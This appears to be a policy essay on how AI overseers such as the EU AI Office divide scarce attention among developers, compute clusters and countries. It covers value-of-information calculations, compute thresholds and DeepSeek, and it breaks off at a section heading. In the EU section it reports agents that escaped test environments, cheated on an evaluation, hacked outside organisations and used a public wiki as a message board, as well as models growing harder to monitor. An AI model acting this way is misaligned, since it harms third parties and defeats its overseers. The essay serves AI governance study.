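# How to divide oversight among AI developers, compute clusters and countries when their future importance is uncertain

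## The problem of dividing oversight among AI actors

Several governments now run bodies that test advanced AI models, enforce rules on the companies that build them or collect reports of harm. An overseer is a body that gathers information about AI actors and can act on it, such as a regulator or a government testing institute. An actor is anything an overseer may watch: a developer (a company or laboratory that builds AI models), a compute cluster (a large group of linked chips on which developers train and run models) or a jurisdiction (a country or other territory with its own laws). Overseers are small and have many actors to watch. The European Union's AI Office, for instance, has to divide a small staff among more than thirty companies.

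Oversight is harder to divide because the relative importance of actors can change within months. An actor's importance is the amount of harm an overseer could avert by noticing a problem there in time. It usually changes because of a capability jump, a rise in what a developer's models can do that is fast and large enough to change how closely the developer needs watching. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose importance rose quickly.

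Epidemiologists have faced a similar choice for much longer. They decide where to look for diseases that may not have arrived yet, and how much to spend to get an earlier or more certain answer. Their methods require numbers that AI overseers mostly lack, so anyone who applies those methods to AI has to state the assumptions involved.

### What an overseer spends and what it can watch

Oversight attention is the staff time, testing effort and access requests that an overseer can spend in a given period. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, describes the aftermath of an incident it had reported in August. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and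 assigned several teams to tighten its own security. It could not resume most testing until around the start of October. During those weeks, a good part of its attention went to its own test environment and was unavailable for overseeing developers.

Access is scarce in a different way, because the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers. For Anthropic, it was the second refusal within a month. An overseer that depends on goodwill presumably cannot ask for everything and has to think about which requests to make.

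Developers are the obvious actors to oversee. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The two models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

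Jurisdictions change more slowly, but someone still has to track them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records the relevant laws provision by provision, with a separate entry for whoever bears each duty. One field records the metric used for any legal threshold. A common metric is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a unit for counting the computation used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or closer scrutiny begin.

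Compute clusters are worth watching because the computation happens before the capability exists. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) noted that for language models, the computation used in development is directly related to the potential for benefit and harm. A government that knows where large amounts of computing are in use may therefore learn early who is about to have a highly capable system. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to monitor what share of the key inputs (talent, data, computing resources and the means to produce them) each actor controls, to learn which actors would need regulating. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something once, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes.

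That in effect tracks future importance separately from current importance. Current importance depends on what an actor's models can do now and how many people they reach. Future importance depends on what the actor could become, and inputs are among the few early signs of it. The AI Security Institute's figures show why the difference matters. An overseer that ranked developers only by present hacking ability would place a developer four to seven months behind the leaders fairly low. If the developer keeps pace, the overseer has only those months before the developer's freely downloadable models can do what the leaders' models can do today.

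The 2021 proposal lists many things worth monitoring and suggests starting with small pilot projects, but it gives no rule for dividing a fixed budget among actors. Any such rule has to trade off the number of actors watched against the effort spent on each.

In *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes too little safety and security "butter" spread over too much development and deployment "bread". He is mainly concerned with talent inside the industry, but he expects policymakers to be stretched in the same way as they assess more and more companies, models and products. He thinks new talent has not fixed the problem because development and deployment are growing faster. He raises two remedies, merging AI projects and slowing development down, but endorses neither. A merger might weaken competition, or speed up capabilities so much that the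 gain disappears. Most overseers could not order either remedy, so they have to divide the capacity they have.

Brundage offers no figures, but *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget in fiscal year 2024 with the $4 billion that Amazon invested in Anthropic alone. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes a US office with 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports of dangerous capabilities. The office would have between $8,000 and $80,000 per report, so how thoroughly it could examine each one would depend on how many it received.

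The depth of oversight also depends on more than one input. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) vary how much model access, data and computing power an auditor has, and measure the joint effect on whether the audit succeeds. They have in mind arrangements ranging from a few embedded evaluators with a great deal of access to many independent auditors with little. If the value of each input depends on the others, an overseer that moves staff to a developer without obtaining better access may gain less than it expects.

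### What a piece of information is worth

Whether an overseer should spend attention on an actor depends on what the overseer would do with what it learned. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when a decision-maker learns something before deciding. Health economists use it to choose which studies to fund. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the central rule that information has value only if it changes the decision.

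The method uses three quantities. The expected value of perfect information is what it would be worth to remove all uncertainty before deciding. If C(a, s) is the cost of action a when the true state of the world is s, then

expected value of perfect information = min over a of E[C(a, s)] − E[min over a of C(a, s)]

where E is the average over everything the decision-maker thinks possible. The first term is the cost of choosing once, in ignorance. The second is the average cost of choosing after seeing the truth. The expected value of sample information is what a particular imperfect test is worth before subtracting its cost. The expected net gain of sampling is what remains after subtracting it. Impalli, Bergland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance*, apply all three to disease surveillance. They add that money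 spent on watching carries an opportunity cost, since it could have gone straight into reducing disease.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a 10% chance of having reached a dangerous capability. If it has and the overseer does nothing, the loss is 100 units. Intervening prevents that loss but causes a loss of 20 units whether or not the danger is real. The expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 units from waiting and 20 units from intervening, so an overseer with no further information should wait.

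With perfect information, the overseer would intervene only when the danger is real, which would reduce the expected loss from 10 to 0.10 × 20 = 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8, which is the most that any test of this developer can be worth.

Now suppose a real test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of the problems that are present, and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless developers. The probability of a positive result is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17, and such a result raises the chance of danger from 10% to 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47%. Waiting would then cost 47 on average, so the overseer intervenes. After a negative result the chance of danger is about 2%, so the overseer waits. The expected cost is 0.17 × 20 = 3.4 for interventions plus 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2 for the dangers the test misses, or 5.4 in total. The test therefore lowers the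 expected cost from 10 to 5.4, a gain of 4.6. If it costs 1 to run, the net gain is 3.6.

At a prior of 1%, the same test is worth nothing because the overseer would wait whatever the result. Even a positive result raises the chance of danger to only about 7.5%, and an expected loss of 7.5 does not justify spending 20. The table gives the same calculation for other priors.

| Chance of danger before testing | Best choice without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the test, before its cost |
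|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Wait | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10% | Wait | 8 | 4.6 |
| 20% | Either | 16 | 11.2 |
| 50% | Intervene | 10 | 1 |
| 60% | Intervene | 8 | 0 |

The test is most valuable when the chance of danger is 20%, the point at which the overseer is undecided about intervening. It has no value below about 3% or above about 53%. At 60%, even a negative result would leave a 25% chance of danger, enough to intervene anyway. This conflicts with risk-based surveillance, the common practice of looking more often where a problem seems more likely, because an actor that looks very dangerous may need action more than another test.

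Most actors that might matter later start at the bottom end of the table. Suppose the overseer can also run a thorough evaluation that never errs and costs 2. At a prior of 1%, the evaluation is worth only 0.8, so running it straight away loses money. It becomes worthwhile once the chance of danger passes 2.5%, whereas intervention is worthwhile only above 20%. A positive result on the first test raises the developer's chance of being dangerous to 7.5%, which justifies the evaluation but not intervention. The overseer then runs the evaluation, which is now worth about 6.

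Positive results come up 10.7% of the time, so the first test is worth roughly 0.107 × (6 − 2), or 0.43, before subtracting its own cost. The first test therefore has to be cheap. It is worth running at a price of 0.1 but not at the earlier price of 1. Epidemiologists reason similarly. *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* suggests that odds of an outbreak as low as 1 to 100 might be enough to start an investigation, while control measures such as vaccination should wait until the expected benefit exceeds the cost of false alarms.

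For AI, the plan works only if the overseer can carry out the second step. If the developer refuses access for the thorough evaluation, the first test is again worth nothing.

A shortcut from clinical trials also helps when there are many actors to assess. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* treats the value of perfect information as a ceiling on the value of a real sample. If even perfect information would not repay the cost of continuing, the researchers can stop without calculating what a real sample would be worth. An overseer could likewise drop any actor for which perfect information would be worth less than the cost of the cheapest test. The overseer would have to repeat this screening, however. If a capability jump takes a developer from 1% to 10%, a test that was worth nothing becomes worth 4.6.

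These numbers depend on assumptions that are hard to satisfy for AI. Jackson and colleagues assume a risk-neutral decision-maker who can put every outcome into one unit and attach a probability to every uncertainty. The size of the loss probably matters most. If it rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the test that was worthless at a prior of 1% is worth about 5.9, because a positive result now justifies intervention. Two overseers who agree about a developer and about the test could therefore still disagree about whether to run it, because they picture catastrophes of different sizes.

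### Waiting for reports and going to look

An overseer can actively test AI actors, or it can wait for information to be sent to it. In public health, *Infectious disease surveillance system descriptors* defines passive surveillance as a system in which doctors and laboratories send in data without prompting. Under active surveillance, the health authority regularly asks for the data. A useful middle option is passive surveillance with zero reporting, in which data providers must file at set intervals even when they have nothing to report. Without this requirement, an authority cannot tell a clinic with nothing to report from one that has stopped reporting, and the same would be true of AI developers.

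According to *Pharmacovigilance in Vaccines*, active surveillance gives the most accurate and timely data but at a significant cost, while passive surveillance covers large areas cheaply but unevenly. *The impact of diarrhoea measurement methods for under 5s* pooled studies from low- and middle-income countries and found that passive surveillance, which counts visits to health facilities, gave estimated rates of childhood diarrhoea 97% lower than community surveys did. No study had compared the two methods directly, so this figure depends on a statistical adjustment, but even if the gap were much smaller, passive surveillance would still miss most cases.

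Two refinements make active surveillance practical with limited resources. An overseer can regularly watch sentinel sites, which are places where activity indicates what is happening elsewhere. It can also use adaptive allocation, which means moving effort between subjects as results arrive.

Gailmard and colleagues make the fullest case for the passive approach to overseeing AI. They propose adverse-event reporting, which drug makers and doctors use to tell regulators about suspected side effects. Developers would have to report a narrow class of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and other companies could report lesser harms voluntarily, and legal protections would encourage honest disclosure. Licensing, auditing and active monitoring all need money up front, and the regulators have little. Reporting suits them better because other people detect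 the problems.

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator can learn little about the size of a risk from reports without also knowing how widely people use the system, and that people can report only the events they recognise. Their survey of earlier systems also shows that passive surveillance can miss harms. RADAR, a partnership of academics and regulators, investigated drug reactions case by case and found harms that neither passive surveillance nor clinical trials had caught.

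Timing is also a problem, because incident reports cover events that have already happened, while a dangerous capability may exist for months before anyone misuses it. Kraprayoon and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report capabilities as well as incidents. They proposed starting with a lean "fire alarm" suited to large, sudden jumps in capability, and moving to continuous monitoring only if the evidence called for it. Like the two-step testing plan above, this design starts with a less demanding check and adds a more demanding one only if the first finds something.

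*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the European Union and California required reports of AI incidents, with New York due to follow in 2027. Elsewhere, an overseer has to rely largely on public databases that volunteers and international bodies compile from the news. An incident count from such a database combines at least three factors: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems and how often each use does harm.

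Mengesha and colleagues' case study of chatbots and self-harm shows that a raw count can be badly misleading. One database yielded two instances for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. But the matches for 2025 included three composite reports, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, so nobody could infer from the increase that harm had risen. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than a hundred times the bottom.

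A companion paper, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of data to sort types of incident into six phases modelled on those of an epidemic: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. It then checks the method on self-driving cars, where a solid benchmark exists because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days.

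The news-based record failed the check. Its monthly counts barely tracked the mandatory reports (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect). The two sources assigned the same phase to 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may come from the news record also covering Tesla cars under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. The news record also had only 75 incidents in more than ten years. Still, an overseer relying on news reports would have missed several shifts that are clear in the mandatory record.

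Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should declare the phases, using the statistics as one input. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the automatic method. It is mainly their own reading of the incident reports, in which they identified the arrival of two self-driving companies and the withdrawal of one.

Their second case, deepfakes, raises a different difficulty, because there was hardly anyone to act against. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. But anonymous users had already copied the deepfake software thousands of times. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, by contrast, regulators had a company to deal with, and it stopped its tests. In value-of-information terms, an early and accurate warning is worth little to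 an overseer with no useful response.

Abraham and colleagues suggest allocating oversight by triage. Incident types in the first two phases would get passive scanning, while those that are expanding rapidly or have become endemic without mitigation would get investigators immediately. This seems reasonable for harms that build up gradually through use, but it would work badly for a developer close to a capability jump, which may have no incidents and would therefore get the least attention. The scheme also ranks types of harm, whereas an overseer assigning staff has to choose among actors. Abraham and colleagues leave to future work where to set the triggers to balance false alarms against missed problems.

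No one seems to have filled that gap. A search in December 2026 of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that applies value-of-information analysis to the choice among AI actors, though one search can miss things. The closest results address different questions. Goyal and colleagues ask what a given audit needs, but not which developer to audit. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes the allocation of scarce red-teaming effort (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as an optimisation problem, but it discusses a company testing its own systems and suggests that an AI might do the optimising.

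Health research is much further along. *Quantifying the potential value of entomological data collection for programmatic decision-making* compared the US President's Malaria Initiative's 2021 to 2023 budget for monitoring mosquitoes and bed nets in African countries, per person at risk in each country, with an estimate of what the information was worth. To do the same, an AI overseer would first have to estimate the probability of a dangerous capability, the cost of intervening and the harm averted for every developer, cluster and country on its list, and most of those estimates would be guesses.

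## The EU AI Office: dividing a small staff among more than thirty companies

An overseer without good estimates of danger can still sort developers by something easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the amount of computation that went into training a model. Providers, the companies that place AI models on the EU market, have more duties as that amount grows. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), enforces these duties. Until August 2026 it could only ask companies to cooperate, but since then it has been able to compel them to answer.

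### How the Act sorts providers

These duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria can still fall outside the rules if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

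The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold. Its provider must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission. This period can start before training ends, as soon as the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold. The provider may argue that its model is an exception.

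Training a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 line. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies, although the model is probably not much more dangerous.

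The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold as a systemic risk, case by case, because of what it can do (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results and the number of users. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. An alert about systemic risk can also lead the AI Office to evaluate a model directly, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

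This amounts to a rule for allocating oversight. Training compute is the first signal, and it takes the Office little work to use because the provider does the calculation and the Office only has to receive it. A false alarm also adds little to the Office's workload, since most of the extra work falls on the provider. The Office can use its discretion to designate models that the signal misses.

The override takes much more work to use. Somebody has to notice a worrying model below the threshold and build a case against it, which uses some of the attention that the threshold was supposed to save. The panel can do part of this work, and the Office can also draw on the channels it has opened for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. These are forms of passive surveillance, with its usual blind spots.

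### How many people do the work

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in a parliamentary answer that the whole Office has more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported her answer in June, a month before Stan's article, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

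The two figures are close, so they probably describe the same unit, counted at different times or by different rules. The larger total includes people with other jobs, since the Office also promotes innovation and the use of AI. The relevant number for safety oversight is therefore about 40 people, which would be little more than one for each of thirty companies if they were divided evenly.

Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a non-profit organisation, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. All 160 would be supervisors, so the closer comparison is with the 40 or so people in the Office's safety unit, perhaps plus some colleagues who handle copyright and other compliance, rather than with the Office's total staff of 140. On that basis, the recommendation would roughly quadruple the team.

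Even a staff of 160 might not keep up with the number of models. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had crossed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 and that 357 will have done so by 2030. Staffing would fall from more than one person per model (40 people for 30 models) to fewer than one for every two (160 for 357). The workload will presumably grow more slowly than the number of models, because companies retire old models and one company may own many of the new ones. Still, the Office will probably have to choose where to focus, even if it hires more people.

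The Office gets some outside help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

### What the Office did with its powers

The Office can demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself, and finally order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

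The Office began with the mildest of these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, distinguishes two sets of questions that went to different groups. One set, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but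 said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months.

Separately, the Office sent questions about copyright to more than thirty companies. It chose those that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered its informal questions.

Other reports merge the two. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, wrote that more than thirty companies had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* linked the requests to the summer's incidents and described them as mostly about safety and copyright. A reader of either report could easily conclude that the Office had questioned thirty companies about safety. Mätzler's account, in which providers of models with systemic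 risk received additional questions, fits Euractiv's report better. The number thirty is therefore a poor measure of how widely the Office spread its safety work.

In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Stan, the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its AI had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

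A timeline in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) records that on 5 September OpenAI confirmed its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May. The same day, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely.

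By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting the same day to discuss losses of control and the difficulty of monitoring new models.

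The panel then contributed its own questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the two companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

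*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies.

### The dispute over escapes during testing

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed.

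Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both sides of that report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official counted the Hugging Face incident as such a case because it also affected EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

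A second argument for the Commission's side is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc's summary of the Bloomberg report. The offence would then be the company's weak precautions, and the escape would be evidence of them. This approach seems to suit an overseer concerned with risk better, because where an escaped agent ends up is partly luck. A developer whose agent attacks a company with no European customers has the same containment problem as OpenAI.

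The dispute affects how useful the companies' answers are to the Office. If Scannell is right, the Office cannot fine anyone for the escapes themselves, however much it learns about them. The answers could still help it decide which released models to evaluate, but they would be much more useful if it could also order better containment before the next test.

### Whether attention followed risk or events

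Before the powers took effect, Christoph said the Office could either wait for a specific failure or send routine requests to every company that had signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In practice it did something in between, and the mixture changed over the autumn.

The copyright requests were a response to missing paperwork and had little to do with the chance of a catastrophe. The August safety requests were more closely tied to risk, because they went to developers of advanced models, but events probably influenced their content. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

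The Office also had some reason to leave out companies it was already talking to, since it presumably knew some of their answers. Under Commission guidelines, companies that sign the code of practice similarly receive more trust, while those that do not can expect more requests. As of May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed.

But OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code and were in close contact with the Commission, yet their agents escaped and their voluntary documents were not enough. The Office could learn something from the companies' cooperation about how easily it could get answers, but apparently much less about whether they could contain their models.

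From October the Office clearly directed its attention in response to events. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since an escape is evidence that a model is capable enough to break out and that its developer's precautions failed. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have ranked near the top of almost any list based on capability. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model by June, before the escapes became public, and by 10 September the agency was testing top models from both companies.

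A better test is how the Office treated developers with similar models and less publicity. Borak lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models had been involved in hacking incidents, but public accounts of the October requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office may have contacted Meta or Google privately. If it did not, it probably chose which companies to contact based more on publicity than on risk.

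Headlines are a poor guide for assigning staff because they depend on who discloses incidents. Outside researchers made the attack on RubyGems public four months after it happened. Experts on the scientific panel worried that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. An overseer that investigates only known incidents will spend most of its time on companies that report their own incidents or whose victims notice them, and may give other companies a reason to stay quiet.

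The Office could reduce this problem with little effort by borrowing zero reporting from public health, where sites report even when they have no cases. It has already asked two companies to list every breach of containment, and could regularly ask all providers of models with systemic risk to do the same. Because the Act allows fines for false or incomplete answers, an answer of zero would be some evidence that no breach had occurred.

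### The triggers in California and New York

Similar laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Both laws also have a revenue test. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers with less revenue that exceed the compute threshold still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models.

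The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training. Amendments in 2026 replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue test. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Training compute | Revenue test | Can officials add a model below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, indicative | None | The mark is only a guide |
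| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | None | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million | No |

A revenue test spares small companies and is easy to check, but it measures how important a developer was last year. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March will not count as large until the following January. A new laboratory could have billions of dollars in investment and almost no sales, and a developer that gives its models away may earn little even if many people use them. If a developer might become important quickly, compute is likely to show this earlier than revenue.

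The higher compute threshold saves less work than it seems to. In mid-2025, probably only a handful of models had passed 10^26 FLOP, while at least 30 had passed 10^25. Sexton cites projections that by 2030, 239 models will have passed 10^26 and 357 will have passed 10^25. The higher threshold would then remove only a third of the models from the list.

### Arguments over counting compute

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. Drawing on earlier work, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that training compute rises with capability and risk, that regulators can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. A threshold also spares smaller developers. A capability test requires an existing model, access to it and skilled people to run the test. For a team of about 40, it is very useful to have a rough measure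 before the model exists.

A model's training compute is open to dispute because somebody has to decide which computation counts. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or train several versions and keep the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers hide a large part of their work.

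If the developer of the hypothetical 9 × 10^24 FLOP model used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a second model that generated the training data, a broad count would give 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a narrow one would stay at 9 × 10^24. The accounting rule would then determine whether the law presumes a systemic risk.

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including failed versions and the training of any model used to teach another. SB 53 counts part of this, including the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

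Developers could still try to game a broad count, for example by publicly releasing a half-finished model and then building on it. Casper and colleagues would normally leave free resources out of the total, but they suggest that regulators count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. They would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners cannot split a project to stay below the threshold.

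A developer could also stay under a compute threshold by replacing machine-generated data, which takes a lot of computation, with data written by people, which costs money but takes no computation. Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold for cost, so that avoiding one threshold pushes the developer towards the other.

If safety work such as filtering dangerous material or testing for misuse counts toward the total, a developer near the threshold has a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society. They would require a justification that an auditor can check, because companies may present ordinary improvements as safety measures.

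Most of these replies require itemised reports that staff must read, so each loophole the Office closes makes its easy-to-use signal take a little more work. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders which points out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute.

The Office would not have to verify every developer's reported computation equally. An audit is worth much more when a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP than when it reports 10^26, because a small correction to the lower figure could change the developer's legal position, while even a large error in the higher one would leave it well above the EU's threshold. The exception is a developer that might be hiding most of its computation, though the Office would need some outside evidence, such as the size of the developer's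 compute cluster, to suspect that.

Even with better accounting, a company could download a powerful model, modify it and report very little computation of its own, because Casper and colleagues do not count resources that other developers provide for free. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. A modification that takes little compute but removes a model's safeguards would usually fall below that threshold.

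Thresholds also become outdated as hardware and training methods improve. Casper and colleagues recommend revising them regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Every year, California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

Revision works best when the change is gradual. If one developer suddenly learns to get much more capability from each FLOP, as many observers concluded DeepSeek had, even an accurate compute count can understate what its model can do. The EU can respond by designating the model if someone at the Office or on the panel notices in time, while California and New York would have to change their laws.

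## DeepSeek: a developer whose importance rose quickly

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a developer that compute thresholds would have missed. Its R1 model alarmed investors and governments in January 2025, although training it took at most about half the compute at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

### From hedge fund project to government concern

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023. The fund backed the laboratory and built its own computing clusters despite American limits on exporting AI chips to China, according to Data Phoenix. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model, which was so cheap to use that it set off a price war among Chinese developers, though few people outside the field noticed.

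DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November 2024. Such models work through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done since September. DeepSeek released V3, a general model, on 26 December and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot by the end of January, and Taiwan and Australia soon banned it from government devices.

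Those first measures were mostly about user data reaching China, but there was also some reason to worry about the model's abilities. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives R1's score on a virology test as 38.6%, against a human average of 22.6%.

DeepSeek has since become one of several leading Chinese developers. Its V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was the most capable Chinese model that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested. By July, models from two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, had overtaken it on at least some measures. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that a wider group of Chinese developers was increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances.

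### How much computation V3 took

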